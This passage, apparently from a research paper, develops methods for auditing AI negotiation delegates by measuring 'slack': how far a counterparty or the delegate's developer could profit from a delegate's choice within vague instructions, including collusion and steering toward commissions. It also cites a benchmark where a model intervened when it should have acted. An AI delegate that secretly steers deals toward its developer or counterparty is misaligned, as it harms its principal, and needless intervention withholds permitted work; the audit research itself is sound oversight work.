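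In the firm's case, E starts with the lowest maximum regret, 0.4, which it reaches against A and D. The delegate asks whether the firm prefers E or A. If the firm prefers E, the price weight is at most 0.6, and C now has the lowest maximum regret, 0.2, which it reaches against D. The delegate then asks whether the firm prefers C or D. If the firm prefers C, the price weight is at least 0.29, and C's maximum regret falls to 0.06. These two answers would reduce the lowest workable tolerance from 0.4 to 0.06.

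A tolerance of zero requires a deal that is best under every function in the utility set. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, hold AI agents to a similar standard. When a preference is missing, the agent should act only if some action is acceptable under all the preferences it might have to serve, and otherwise it should ask. No deal in the example meets this standard, so the delegate would have to go back to the firm. In their benchmark, though, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra erred mostly by intervening when it should have acted. Tasks that called for action accounted for 303 of its 321 incorrect or unreadable decisions.

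### Regret and the choice of scale

A common reason to prefer a regret test is that it gives the principal a guarantee. As *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains, if a choice has a maximum regret of δ, no alternative can beat it by more than δ, whichever of the possible utility functions is true. Methods that average over the possible functions need a probability for each, and brief instructions don't supply those probabilities. *UCP-Networks* (2013) describes minimax regret as reasonable without them.

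The main objection to using maximum regret is that it depends on how the analyst scales utility. Suppose the auditor scores price from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1 and still allows any weights. The same rankings of deals remain possible, so A to E are still undominated and A to D are still potentially optimal. But E's maximum regret rises from 0.4 to 0.8, because the firm might care only about price and miss A, which is now worth 2. B's maximum regret stays at 0.5, so B replaces E as the deal with the lowest maximum regret, although neither the contracts nor the firm's preferences have changed.

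One reply is to fix the scale by a rule before computing anything. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) first rescales every vector of preference weights to the same length. This prevents an auditor from changing the scale to suit a result, but the rule is still a convention, and another rule could favour a different deal.

A better reply, where the contract allows it, is to measure regret in money. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the full range of the price score is worth €10,000 and the price weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. B's worst case is a loss of 0.06 at a price weight of 0.4, which is equivalent to 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 of the price range, or €1,500. C's worst case is the same loss at a price weight of 0.6, or €1,000. E's worst case is €2,000. B and C have the same worst-case loss in utility, but C's is smaller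 in euros, so a tolerance of €1,200 would pass only C.

Converting regret from utility to euros helps because the firm can say whether it would accept a possible loss of €1,500, but few principals could judge a loss of 0.06 points of utility. The conversion fails if price might have no weight at all, because then no sum of money makes up for lost flexibility. The auditor must also assume that each euro matters equally to the firm, at least over the range at stake. The scaling objection is a good reason to state the unit beside every regret figure, but the regret test is not arbitrary if the principal has agreed to the unit.

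A tolerance chosen for one negotiation may not suit the next. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that a regret bound for one set of feasible options does not generally hold for another. An auditor who compares delegates across several negotiations should recompute the minimax regret for each and check that the common tolerance is at least as large as the highest value.

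### Combining dominance with a regret limit

Dominance should be the default test because it needs no tolerance and no agreement about scale. It works well when the instructions are fairly precise. When they are vague, deals such as A and D can pass even though the firm's loss might be as large as the entire scale. A regret limit can then remove them, as the table shows for a tolerance of 0.6.

| Test | Passing deals (any weight) | Counterparty's slack | Passing deals (0.4 to 0.6) | Counterparty's slack |
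|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A, B, C, D, E | €600 | B, C | €300 |
| Potential optimality | A, B, C, D | €600 | B, C | €300 |
| Maximum regret of at most 0.6 | B, C, E, F | €700 | All six | €800 |
| Dominance and maximum regret of at most 0.6 | B, C, E | €400 | B, C | €300 |

When any weight is allowed, each test removes at least one deal that the other would pass. Dominance removes F, the counterparty's favourite deal, and the regret limit removes A and D. Together they leave a slack of €400, less than either test leaves alone. With the narrower weights, dominance removes every deal except B and C, and the regret limit removes no others.

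The case for combining the two tests follows from their definitions. If deal y dominates deal x, then y is at least as good as x under every candidate utility function, so its maximum regret cannot be higher. If x meets the regret tolerance, y therefore does too. This means the auditor can apply the tests in either order. It also means that at least one deal passes both tests if the list of deals is finite and the tolerance is at least the minimax regret.

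Combining a regret limit with potential optimality is riskier than combining it with the dominance test, because potential optimality can rule out every deal within the limit. For example, if any weight is allowed and the tolerance is 0.4, E is the only deal within the limit. E is never the best deal, so it fails potential optimality, but it passes the dominance test.

The auditor should set the tolerance, preferably with the principal, before looking at the signed deal. Otherwise it is easy to set it just above the deal's regret to excuse the deal, or just below to condemn it. With a price weight from 0.4 to 0.6, any limit in points of utility either passes both B and C or rejects both.

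## Turning the passing set into a number

Once a test has sorted the deals, the slack takes one subtraction. Let P be the passing set and g(x) the beneficiary's gain from deal x:

slack = the largest value of g(x) over all x in P − the smallest value of g(x) over all x in P

With a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6, only B and C pass the dominance test, so the counterparty's slack is €300. The developer gains €40 from B and €10 from C, so its slack is €30. A regret tolerance of 0.08 also admits E. This raises the counterparty's slack to €400, because E is worth €700 to it. The developer's slack stays at €30, because its €20 gain from E falls between its gains from B and C.

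Statisticians use the same construction to measure how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. In *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, Coker, Rudin and King (2018) define a "hacking interval" as the smallest and largest values of a result, such as a regression coefficient, that a researcher could reach through reasonable choices. One version lists the permitted choices. Another, the tethered interval, includes every model that fits the data well enough, much as a regret tolerance includes every deal that is only slightly worse than the best. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes tethered intervals as the range of a statistic across the "Rashomon set", the models that perform about equally well but disagree on individual cases.

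Coker and colleagues report a range rather than an average because an average requires a probability for every permitted choice, and researchers rarely have the information to supply one. An auditor averaging the counterparty's gain over the passing set would likewise have to say how likely a faithful delegate is to sign each deal.

### Whose gain counts

The auditor should not add the developer's slack to the counterparty's, because the developer does better under B and the counterparty does better under C. No single switch between passing deals gives the counterparty €300 more and also gives the developer €30 more. If the two might collude, the auditor should add their gains for each deal and then take the range of the totals.

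| Beneficiary | Gain from B | Gain from C | Gain from E | Slack under dominance | Slack at regret tolerance 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | €300 | €600 | €700 | €300 | €400 |
| Developer | €40 | €10 | €20 | €30 | €30 |
| Both together | €340 | €610 | €720 | €270 | €380 |

Collusion is plausible here because the developer loses €30 if its delegate signs C instead of B, while the counterparty gains €300. Any secret payment between those two amounts from the counterparty to the developer leaves both better off.

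Human brokers show why the intermediary's own gain needs a separate calculation. In *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, Barwick, Pathak and Wong studied 653,475 home listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes with lower commissions for buyers' agents were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. The researchers attribute this to buyers' agents steering clients away from these homes, rather than to differences in sellers' preferences or listing agents' effort. Buyers who have not said exactly what they want would find such steering hard to spot, and an auditor who measured only the sellers' gains would miss the agents' reason for steering.

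When the beneficiary is the delegate, the auditor first has to name a quantity the delegate gains, such as a rating for each closed deal, so that there are values to subtract.

### The full range and the loyal baseline

The slack compares the beneficiary's best passing deal with its worst, but a faithful delegate might not have signed the worst. If the auditor knows that it would have signed deal b, the most the beneficiary could gain from disloyalty is

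gain above baseline = the largest value of g(x) over all x in P − g(b)

This is never more than the slack if b itself passes, and it can be much less. At equal weights, B and C are both worth 0.65 to the firm, but the counterparty's possible extra gain is €300 if the auditor takes B as the baseline and zero if the auditor takes C.

*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) takes rationality to require only that a choice be undominated. Both deals are undominated, so choosing one as the baseline requires a further rule.

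The simplest rule is to use the midpoint of the possible weights. It is easy to explain to a principal and treats both ends of the interval alike. In the example, B and C tie at the midpoint, so the auditor still has to choose between them. With more issues, "midpoint" also becomes ambiguous. If a principal ranks price above delivery and delivery above flexibility, averaging the three corners of the allowed set gives price a weight of 0.61, delivery 0.28 and flexibility 0.11. Taking the middle of each weight's own range and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15.

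Minimax regret describes a careful delegate better, but the baseline it picks depends on the scale used to measure regret. B and C have the same maximum regret in points of utility, but C's is smaller in euros, so C becomes the baseline and the counterparty's extra gain disappears.

Random choice favours neither side and needs no scale. If a faithful delegate would toss a coin between B and C, the counterparty expects to gain €450, and disloyalty can add at most €150. But the average depends on how the deals are listed. If the counterparty offers C in two versions, one slightly cheaper and the other slightly more flexible, the expected gain rises to about €500 and the most that disloyalty can add falls to about €100.

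Tossing coins can also harm the principal. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who systematically randomises between options they cannot compare may lose money over a chain of decisions, and that deliberately selecting one avoids the loss. For instance, suppose the firm holds C and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap it for B. If it gets B, it tosses again to decide whether to swap B for a copy of C that costs €100 more. The firm has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the contract it started with, at €100 more. This counts against delegates that toss coins in a series of related decisions, but an auditor can still use the average as a neutral reference point for a single deal.

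| Baseline | Counterparty's extra gain (0.4 to 0.6) | Counterparty's extra gain (any weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint weight | €300 from B, €0 from C | €500 from B, €200 from C |
| Minimax regret in utility | €300 from B, €0 from C | €100 from E |
| Random undominated deal | €150 | €280 |
| None (full slack) | €300 | €600 |

Observation can sometimes replace these rules. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared the homes that estate agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controls for observable differences. These sales are a natural baseline for loyal behaviour because the agents were serving only their own interests. A single sale would still prove little, because a client who never said how much a quick sale was worth cannot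 show that the agent should have waited.

An auditor could run a similar comparison on an AI delegate by giving it the same brief without the developer's commission and using the deals it then signs as the baseline. This would detect the effect of the commission but not a general habit of conceding. A delegate that signs C in both conditions would appear loyal by this measure, whatever its reason for preferring C.

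One can also locate a decision within the range without naming a loyal one. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) take all the predictive models whose average loss stays within a chosen tolerance, compute the smallest and largest disparity between groups that these models could produce, and see where an existing model lies. They found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, produced a larger disparity between Black and white defendants than any model in the set would. A signed deal can lie outside its range in the same way. F gives the counterparty €1,000, €400 more than any undominated deal does when the price weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

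The full slack is the safer headline figure because calculating it doesn't require assuming what a faithful delegate would have done. The gain above a baseline is more informative when there is good evidence for the baseline, but the auditor should set the baseline, like the regret tolerance, before seeing the signed deal.

### Euros and shares

Euros are the right unit for measuring what influence over the delegate is worth, and they can be added up across negotiations. But €300 of slack is a much larger share of a €2,000 contract than of a €2 million one, and some beneficiaries gain something other than money.

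An alternative measure divides the slack by the range of the beneficiary's gain over all attainable deals. The counterparty's gain runs from €200 for A to €1,000 for F, so its slack of €300 is 37.5% of its range. The developer's gain runs from zero to €50, so its slack of €30 is 60%. By this measure the developer has more at stake in the delegate's choice, although its slack is only a tenth as large in euros.

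Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) explain in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the raw numbers for two parties have no common unit and can't be compared directly. Dividing by the range removes the effect of the scale. Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's capability with a related fraction, which is how far its choice lies between the worst and the best response open to it.

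This share has a weakness, which is that deals nobody would sign can change it. Without F, the slack would still be €300, but the counterparty's range would shrink to €600 and the share would rise to 50%. If the counterparty instead added an outrageous offer worth €3,200 to itself, the share would fall to 10%. Comparing shares across negotiations therefore requires using the same rule for the attainable set in each.

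Another option is to divide the slack by the joint surplus, which is the parties' combined gain over having no deal. This is straightforward when price is the only issue, because every euro one side gives up goes to the other. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* scores its price negotiations this way, and the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 1.

With several issues, someone has to convert the principal's utility into money, and the conversion depends on the weight the principal left open. Suppose the firm would be as well off with no deal as with F, and the price range is again worth €10,000. At equal weights, C gives the firm €5,000 more than no deal and the counterparty €600 more, for a joint surplus of €5,600. The €300 slack is 5.4% of that surplus. At a price weight of 0.4, the largest joint surplus is €7,600, and the slack is 3.9% of it. At 0.6, the largest is about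 €4,970, and the slack is 6.0% of it.

The denominator should be the largest surplus that a single deal can deliver. Adding up each party's favourite outcome gives too high a figure, because the parties usually cannot all get their favourites at once. Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars that would each get 6 from having the motorway to themselves and 2 from the beach road. Averaging their favourite outcomes gives 6, but they cannot both have the motorway alone. The best they can do is take different roads, which averages 4.

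### What the principal pays for the beneficiary's gain

The slack leaves out the cost to the principal. An auditor who learns the firm's true weight can compare the two by working out an exchange rate:

exchange rate = the beneficiary's extra gain ÷ the principal's loss

If the true price weight is 0.6, the firm's utility is 0.68 for B and 0.62 for C. Signing C instead of B lowers the firm's utility by 0.06 and gives the counterparty €300. At that weight, 0.06 of utility equals a tenth of the price range, or €1,000, so the counterparty gains 30 cents for each euro the firm loses. Other weights give very different results.

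| True price weight | Firm's change from signing C instead of B | Same change in euros | Counterparty's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.06 | +€1,500 | +€300 |
| 0.5 | 0 | €0 | +€300 |
| 0.55 | −0.03 | −€545 | +€300 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | −€1,000 | +€300 |

At a price weight of 0.5 or less, the counterparty gains from C and the firm loses nothing. Between 0.5 and about 0.53, the firm loses less than the counterparty gains, so the counterparty could compensate the firm for accepting C and still come out ahead. Above that, the firm loses more than the counterparty gains, so steering the delegate to C leaves the two of them worse off in total.

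The developer's exchange rate is worse than the counterparty's. If the true price weight is 0.4 and the delegate signs B to earn its developer an extra €30, the firm loses €1,500, or €50 for each euro the developer gains. An auditor who ranked the risks by slack alone would put the developer far below the counterparty and could overlook this worse exchange rate.

When the true weight is unknown, the auditor can give only a range. Signing C instead of B leaves the firm anywhere from €1,500 better off to €1,000 worse off.

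### When price can fall freely

So far the packages have been indivisible. If the delegate can bargain each package's price down by any amount, the counterparty's slack disappears under the dominance test. The result follows from the definition of dominance and needs these assumptions:

- Every function in the utility set prefers a lower price when the other terms stay the same.
- The counterparty's gain falls continuously as the price falls, and the price of every package can fall until the counterparty reaches its reservation value.
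- The counterparty accepts any deal at or above its reservation value, and the auditor knows that value and counts all such deals as attainable.

If a deal leaves the counterparty above its reservation value, the counterparty would still accept a slightly lower price for the same package, so the cheaper deal is attainable. Every function in the utility set ranks the cheaper deal higher, so it dominates the original. An undominated deal must therefore leave the counterparty exactly at its reservation value. The counterparty's highest and lowest gains over the passing set are then equal, and its slack is zero.

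The firm's missing trade-offs do not matter here, because all its possible utility functions assign higher utility to a lower price. The same is true if some of the functions give price no weight, as long as none increases with price and at least one decreases with it.

Contract theorists use the same argument for a principal with one known objective. In *Module 5*, a set of lecture notes on hiring, Georgiadis supposes that a worker gets more than their outside option. The employer could then cut the wage slightly without losing the worker, so the original wage was not optimal. *Base (Symmetric Information) Model for Contract Theory* applies the argument to payments that vary with the outcome, all of which the employer could reduce together.

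In the six-deal example, suppose the counterparty's reservation value is a gain of zero and each €100 off the price adds 0.01 to the price score. The delegate can get B for €300 less and C for €600 less, which raises their price scores to 0.83 and 0.56. With a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6, these cheaper versions of B and C are the only undominated deals, and the counterparty gains nothing from either.

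The developer's slack is still €30 if its commission stays at €40 for B and €10 for C, because the price cuts come out of the counterparty's money. The firm's possible loss from self-interested steering grows, because the price cuts improved C more than B. At a true price weight of 0.4, signing B instead of C now costs the firm €1,800, up from €1,500. The same argument would remove the developer's slack only if the delegate could also bargain the commission away and pass the saving to the firm.

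#### What brings the counterparty's slack back

The result fails for indivisible packages because the cheaper version that would dominate a deal is not on offer. This is why the original example has a slack of €300. Prices that move in steps weaken the result less. If each cut must be €200, the delegate can reduce the counterparty's gain to €100 on B and to zero on C, so the slack is €100. In general, the slack is less than one step, because a deal is dominated if the counterparty could still accept another cut.

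A price floor has a similar effect. If the delegate can negotiate at most €400 off any package, B's gain still falls to zero, but C's stops at €200, so the slack is €200. Georgiadis describes the equivalent for employment, where a worker who cannot pay money back may keep more than their outside option is worth. In his example, high effort costs the worker c and always succeeds, while low effort succeeds with probability p. To make high effort worthwhile without fining the worker for failure, the employer must pay c/(1 − p) for a success. If p is 0.5, the worker gets 2c for effort that costs c.

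Not knowing the counterparty's reservation value matters most in practice. Suppose the auditor knows only that the counterparty needs a gain of somewhere between zero and €250. Then a deal that leaves it with nothing and a deal that leaves it with €250 may each be the best the firm could get. If the auditor excuses any deal that would be undominated under some possible reservation value, the counterparty's slack is €250. If the true value later comes out, judging every deal by it would bring the slack back to zero, but would also fault the delegate for not knowing something the counterparty had good reason to hide.

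A delegate can try to find the counterparty's limit by making high demands, but it risks driving the counterparty away. In Liu's benchmark, from the fifth turn on, the counterparty walks away if the delegate twice in a row asks for far more than the counterparty could accept. A rule-based delegate that never conceded lost the counterparty this way in 97% of scenarios. A delegate that discloses its principal's limit risks conceding too much instead. When Liu added one sentence revealing that limit to an otherwise careful rule-based delegate, every agreement it reached was exactly at the limit.

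The zero-slack result also depends on the dominance test. A regret tolerance permits some overpayment, even when price can fall freely and everybody knows the reservation value. With a tolerance of 0.06 points of utility and a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6, package C passes at any price up to €300 above the lowest the counterparty would accept. No other package passes at any price, so the slack is €300. Also requiring deals to be undominated would reduce the slack to zero.

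## Computing the extremes without listing every deal

With six deals, an auditor can read the counterparty's highest and lowest gains off a table. A contract with 20 yes-or-no issues has more than a million possible deals, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. If a price or quantity can take any value, nobody can list the deals at all. The auditor then has to find the two extremes by optimisation:

maximise g(x) over all x in P, and minimise g(x) over all x in P

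As before, g(x) is the beneficiary's gain and P is the passing set. When P contains the undominated deals, mathematicians call optimising g over P "optimisation over the efficient set", where "efficient" means undominated. Philip (1972) posed the problem in *Algorithms for the vector maximization problem* and wrote that it "seems not to have been considered before".

Most algorithms developed since then test dominance by comparing solutions on each of several objectives. An auditor can use these algorithms by treating the principal's utility at each corner of the allowed weights as one objective. If the price weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, there are two objectives, however many deals are on offer. A complete ranking of ten issues gives ten objectives. Interval statements can give many more. If each of ten issues can have a weight from 0 to 0.2, there are 252 objectives.

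### Why the problem is hard

Standard optimisation software finds the best solution that satisfies a list of constraints. Dominance is awkward to write as a constraint because whether a deal is dominated depends on all the other deals.

The undominated set is also usually not convex, which is inconvenient for this computation. Suppose the firm can split its order between packages, so that its scores and the counterparty's gain are averages over the parts. If any weight is allowed, A and D are both undominated. An order split equally between them scores 0.5 on price and 0.5 on flexibility, and E beats it on both, so a mixture of two undominated deals can be dominated. Kuno (2010), in *Linear Optimization over Efficient Sets*, explains that the undominated set in a linear problem is what remains after removing one convex set, the dominated solutions, from another.

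Without convexity, a search that only moves to better neighbouring solutions can stop before reaching the best one. In an example from Philip, two terms can each take any value from 0 to 1. The table shows the four corners and labels the quantity to be maximised as the beneficiary's gain.

| Terms | Principal's two objectives | Beneficiary's gain | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
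| (1, 0) | −1 and 2 | −1 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | −3 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | −2 and 1 | 2 | No |

The undominated solutions form a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (1, 1). A search that starts at (0, 0) and follows this path stops immediately, because the first step lowers the gain, so it misses the best undominated solution, (1, 1). A search that ignores dominance picks (0, 1), which (1, 0) dominates. To fix this, Philip adds a constraint that the gain must be at least as high as the best found so far. The search then follows the edge of this constraint from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), where it rejoins the path and climbs to (1, 1).

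Such remedies can take a very long time on large problems. Kuno proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items fits a weight limit and reaches a target value. Kuno represents each yes-or-no choice by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a second quantity that takes its maximum allowed value in every undominated solution. That maximum is zero only if the first number is exactly 0 or 1. Finding the undominated solution with the smallest total of these second quantities therefore answers the knapsack question, even though every variable can take fractional values. Kuno expected the problem to remain hard with only two objectives but did not prove it.

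Van Rossum and Dollevoet call the linear version of the problem Max-Pareto and prove that deciding whether any undominated solution reaches a given gain is NP-complete. Their proof uses the problem of assigning objects to people, with at most one object each. They first show that if no other assignment dominates a given one, no mixture of assignments does either. Allowing fractional assignments therefore doesn't make the problem easier than the version with whole objects, which was already known to be hard.

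One extreme is easy to find when the counterparty loses exactly what the principal gains, with the principal's gain measured as a sum of the objectives with positive weights. Ordinary optimisation finds the deal that maximises this sum, which is undominated and gives the counterparty its lowest gain. The counterparty's highest gain from an undominated deal can still be hard to find, because minimising the same sum usually leads to a dominated deal.

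### Indivisible deals

For a small set of deals, the auditor can compute each deal's utility at every corner and compare all the pairs. Ten yes-or-no issues make about 524,000 pairs, which a laptop can check in seconds, but twenty issues make about 550 billion.

The auditor often doesn't need to check every deal, because the slack depends only on the two extremes. The auditor can sort the deals by the beneficiary's gain, test them from the top until one passes, and then do the same from the bottom. For the counterparty, with any price weight allowed, F fails and D passes from the top, and A passes from the bottom, so three tests give the slack of €600. If the price weight is limited to between 0.4 and 0.6, this method saves no tests, because A, D, E and F all fail before the search reaches B and C.

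Existing software can list undominated solutions, but an auditor should check whether the list is complete. *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025) describes an open-source package for the Julia programming language and notes that some algorithms find only a representative set. Such a set can leave out the deal with the highest or lowest gain.

For larger problems, Tamby and Vanderpooten (2023), in *Optimizing over the Efficient Set of a Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization Problem*, offer a search that visits only part of the undominated set. Applied to the beneficiary's highest gain, it works roughly as follows:

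1. Choose a region of possible objective values where undominated deals might still be found.
2. Find the highest gain there while ignoring dominance. If it is no higher than that of the best undominated deal found so far, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, find a deal that beats the current best, and replace it with an undominated deal that is at least as good for the principal on every objective.
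4. Update the best gain if the new deal improves on it, remove everything the new deal dominates, and repeat until no region is left.

The second step saves the most work because one calculation can rule out many deals. Tamby and Vanderpooten compared their algorithm with the one in Boland, Charkhgard and Savelsbergh's *A new method for optimizing a linear function over the efficient set* (2017). They tested both on knapsack problems with 100 items and assignment problems that matched 30 tasks to 30 machines, using ten random problems of each type and a limit of two hours per problem.

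| Problem | Objectives | Mean time, Tamby and Vanderpooten | Mean time, Boland and colleagues | Undominated points generated by the newer method (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 3 | 17 s | 86 s | 173 |
| Knapsack | 4 | 136 s | 1,457 s | 561 |
| Knapsack | 5 | 720 s | Two problems unsolved | 1,072 |
| Assignment | 3 | 170 s | 2,134 s | 476 |
| Assignment | 4 | 3,396 s | None solved | 3,268 |

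A contract with 100 yes-or-no issues and a limit on total concessions resembles a knapsack problem with 100 items, so these results suggest that exact calculation is practical if the principal's statements leave only a few corners. Ouail and Chergui (2019), in *Hyperbolic Optimization over the Integer Efficient Set of MOILFP*, also avoid listing the undominated set, and their method allows both the gain and the objectives to be ratios, such as output per worker. They solved random problems with up to 120 variables, 100 constraints and six objectives.

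### Divisible deals

A divisible deal is undominated exactly when it is best under some strictly positive weights. Philip stated this equivalence in 1972, and van Rossum and Dollevoet build their method on it. Their software searches for such weights instead of comparing the deal with every other deal.

Let Ax ≤ b be the constraints that define the attainable deals, and let row k of the matrix U give the principal's utility at corner k. The highest gain then comes from this program:

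maximise g(x) over x, λ and η, subject to

- Ax ≤ b
- λₖ ≥ 1 for every corner k
- Aᵀη = Uᵀλ and η ≥ 0
- λᵀUx ≥ bᵀη

The numbers λ are the supporting weights. By linear programming duality, bᵀη is at least the highest weighted total of any attainable deal, so the last constraint forces x to reach that total. Requiring each weight to be at least 1, instead of just positive, excludes no deals, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which deals have the highest total. Minimising g(x) under the same constraints gives the lowest gain.

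The program is bilinear because the last constraint multiplies two unknowns, λ and x. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi can solve bilinear programs to a proven optimum, but this may take a long time. *Decomposition algorithms for globally solving mathematical programs with affine equilibrium constraints* (Muu, Quoc and colleagues, 2011) writes the problem in a similar form and proposes subdividing only the space of weights. This should help when a contract has many variables but the principal's preferences have few corners.

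Van Rossum and Dollevoet tested their bilinear program on 20 random problems, in which 10 to 100 people each received at most one object. The aim was to find the undominated assignment with the highest welfare. They compared the program with an integer program designed for this task, giving each method ten minutes. The integer program proved its answer optimal on the five smallest problems, but no method finished on any problem with 50 or more people. With 75 people and 750 objects, the bilinear program found a welfare of 31,145, compared with 30,629 for the integer program. With 100 people and 100 objects, the bilinear program found no solution. Each person was a separate objective, so an auditor with only two or three corners may face an easier problem.

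They also had to limit the supporting weights to avoid numerical errors, which can exclude the true optimum. They prove that, with n people, one weight may have to be (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ times another, which is about 387 million for 10 people. With 10 people and 50 objects, all three versions of the bilinear program stopped at a welfare of 224, although the integer program found 233. An auditor who limits the weights may therefore report too little slack.

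Supporting weights can also miss deals when packages are indivisible. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of undominated solutions that weighted sums cannot reach may grow exponentially with problem size. Deal E is undominated, but weighted sums cannot reach it. If D were unavailable and any price weight were allowed, E would give the counterparty its highest undominated gain, €700, and the slack would be €500. A search using supporting weights would find only A, B and C and report a slack of €400.

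Curved utility functions cause similar trouble. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) points out that even trying every possible weight can miss undominated solutions. Tang and Lu (2026), in *ParetoM3*, propose a method for smooth objectives that are not convex. Their guarantee covers points where small changes bring no further improvement. These may fall short of the true extreme, so an auditor could report too little slack. The guarantee also concerns weakly undominated solutions, for which no alternative is strictly better on every objective. Some of these are dominated in the usual sense, so the auditor could also report too much slack.

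### Why a regret limit is easier

With divisible deals and linear utilities, a regret limit avoids the bilinear constraint. Because regret is largest at a corner, the auditor first finds the best available utility, Mₖ, at each corner wₖ:

Mₖ = the largest value of u(x, wₖ) over all attainable x

If ε is the regret tolerance, the highest gain comes from

maximise g(x) subject to Ax ≤ b and u(x, wₖ) ≥ Mₖ − ε for every corner k

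and the lowest from minimising g(x) under the same constraints. If the gain is also linear, these are ordinary linear programs. With K corners, K + 2 of them give the slack. The passing set is convex, because if two deals each stay within the limit at every corner, so does any mixture of them.

For example, suppose the firm can split its order among the six packages, the price weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.08. The best utility at each corner is 0.68, so a deal must be worth at least 0.60 at both. The counterparty gains the most, €700, from E and the least, about €291, from an order with one eleventh on A's terms and the rest on B's. The slack is therefore about €409, slightly more than the €400 for indivisible packages.

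If the packages are indivisible, the same constraints give an integer program. This can still be hard to solve, but the software no longer has to check for dominance. If the auditor requires deals to pass both tests, the difficulty of checking for dominance returns, but the two linear programs still give limits that the true extremes cannot exceed.

### Why random sampling understates the slack

Generating many passing deals at random and reporting the range of the beneficiary's gains can miss most of the slack. Suppose a contract has 100 equally important issues, and the counterparty will concede any 50 of them. Every deal in which the principal wins 50 issues is equally good for the principal, so none dominates another. The beneficiary, here the developer, earns 1 for each win among a particular 50 issues.

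The developer's gain ranges from 0 to 50, depending on which issues the delegate wins. A random deal contains about 25 of the paying issues, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. In a sample of 1,000 deals, the gain would typically range from about 17 to 33, which would put the slack at about 16 instead of 50. Even in a sample of a million, it would typically range only from about 13 to 37. Only one deal in about 10²⁹ gives the developer the full 50.

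Drawing random weights and finding the best deal for each gives a sample with the same narrow range. If the weights are unknown and the auditor draws them the same way for every issue, the best deal wins the 50 issues with the largest weights, which are again a random set of 50.

A delegate that favours its developer can deliberately pick the issues that benefit it. The auditor should search for the extremes just as deliberately, and report a range found by sampling as a lower bound on the slack.

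### Checking a result

A search that stops early gives the best deal found so far, so the auditor also needs a limit on how much better the true extreme could be. Solving a relaxation, an easier version of the problem that drops some of the requirements, can provide that limit. Without the dominance requirement, the counterparty's gain in the six-deal example runs from €200 to €1,000, so its slack can be at most €800. With a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the true slack is €300.

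Such limits can be loose. In a worked example, Ouail and Chergui find a value of 5.92 when they ignore dominance, but their first undominated solution is worth only 1.17. In van Rossum and Dollevoet's largest test, with 100 people and 1,000 objects, the best welfare found was 55,290, but the integer program's proven upper limit was 99,935. If a gap remains at either end, the auditor should report the slack as a range. The lower figure uses the highest and lowest gains found, and the upper uses the proven limits. A bilinear program with limited weights does not give a valid limit.

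The auditor should also confirm that each reported extreme really is undominated. For a deal x, this takes one more program:

maximise the sum over all corners k of u(y, wₖ) − u(x, wₖ), subject to y being attainable and u(y, wₖ) ≥ u(x, wₖ) for every k

If the maximum is positive, the resulting y dominates x; if it is zero, no attainable deal does. For E, with a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.10, and both B and C reach it. For divisible deals, this check is a linear program even when finding the extreme was hard. For indivisible deals, it is an integer program. The check can catch a deal that passed only because of rounding errors in the solver, but it doesn't show that a deal has the highest or lowest gain.

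Finally, the auditor should run the same software on small problems with known answers. Van Rossum and Dollevoet prove that, in a linear problem with divisible deals, at least one optimal solution lies at a corner of the attainable set, so for a small problem the auditor can list the corners and test each one. In Philip's square, the undominated corners have gains of 0, −1 and 1, so the correct slack is 2. Software that stops at (0, 0) when looking for the highest gain would report a slack of 1. For indivisible deals, the auditor can use the six-deal example without D, where software that relies on supporting weights would report €400 instead of €500.

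## How slack changes with the number of issues

Adding issues to a negotiation usually increases the number of undominated deals, often very quickly. The slack may grow, stay the same or shrink, because it depends on how much the beneficiary's gain varies across the undominated deals. A contract with hundreds of undominated deals can have no slack for the counterparty and a lot for the developer.

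### From issues to objectives

Most research on the number of undominated options comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of how to optimise several quantities at once. This research applies here because each corner of the set of allowed weights acts as one objective.

If the firm has said nothing about its weights, each issue has a corner where it carries all the weight, so ten issues give ten objectives. But a new issue adds no objective if the firm has said exactly how it compares with an old one. Suppose delivery joins price and flexibility, and the firm says delivery matters exactly half as much as price. There are then only two corners, one with all the weight on flexibility and the other with two thirds on price and one third on delivery. If the firm has stated every weight exactly, there is one objective however many issues there are.

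The number of corners is also a poor measure of how different the objectives are. If the price weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and price and flexibility scores are independent and equally variable, utilities at the two corners have a correlation of 0.92. If the scores are also normally distributed, one of two random deals dominates the other about 87% of the time, compared with 50% when any weight is allowed.

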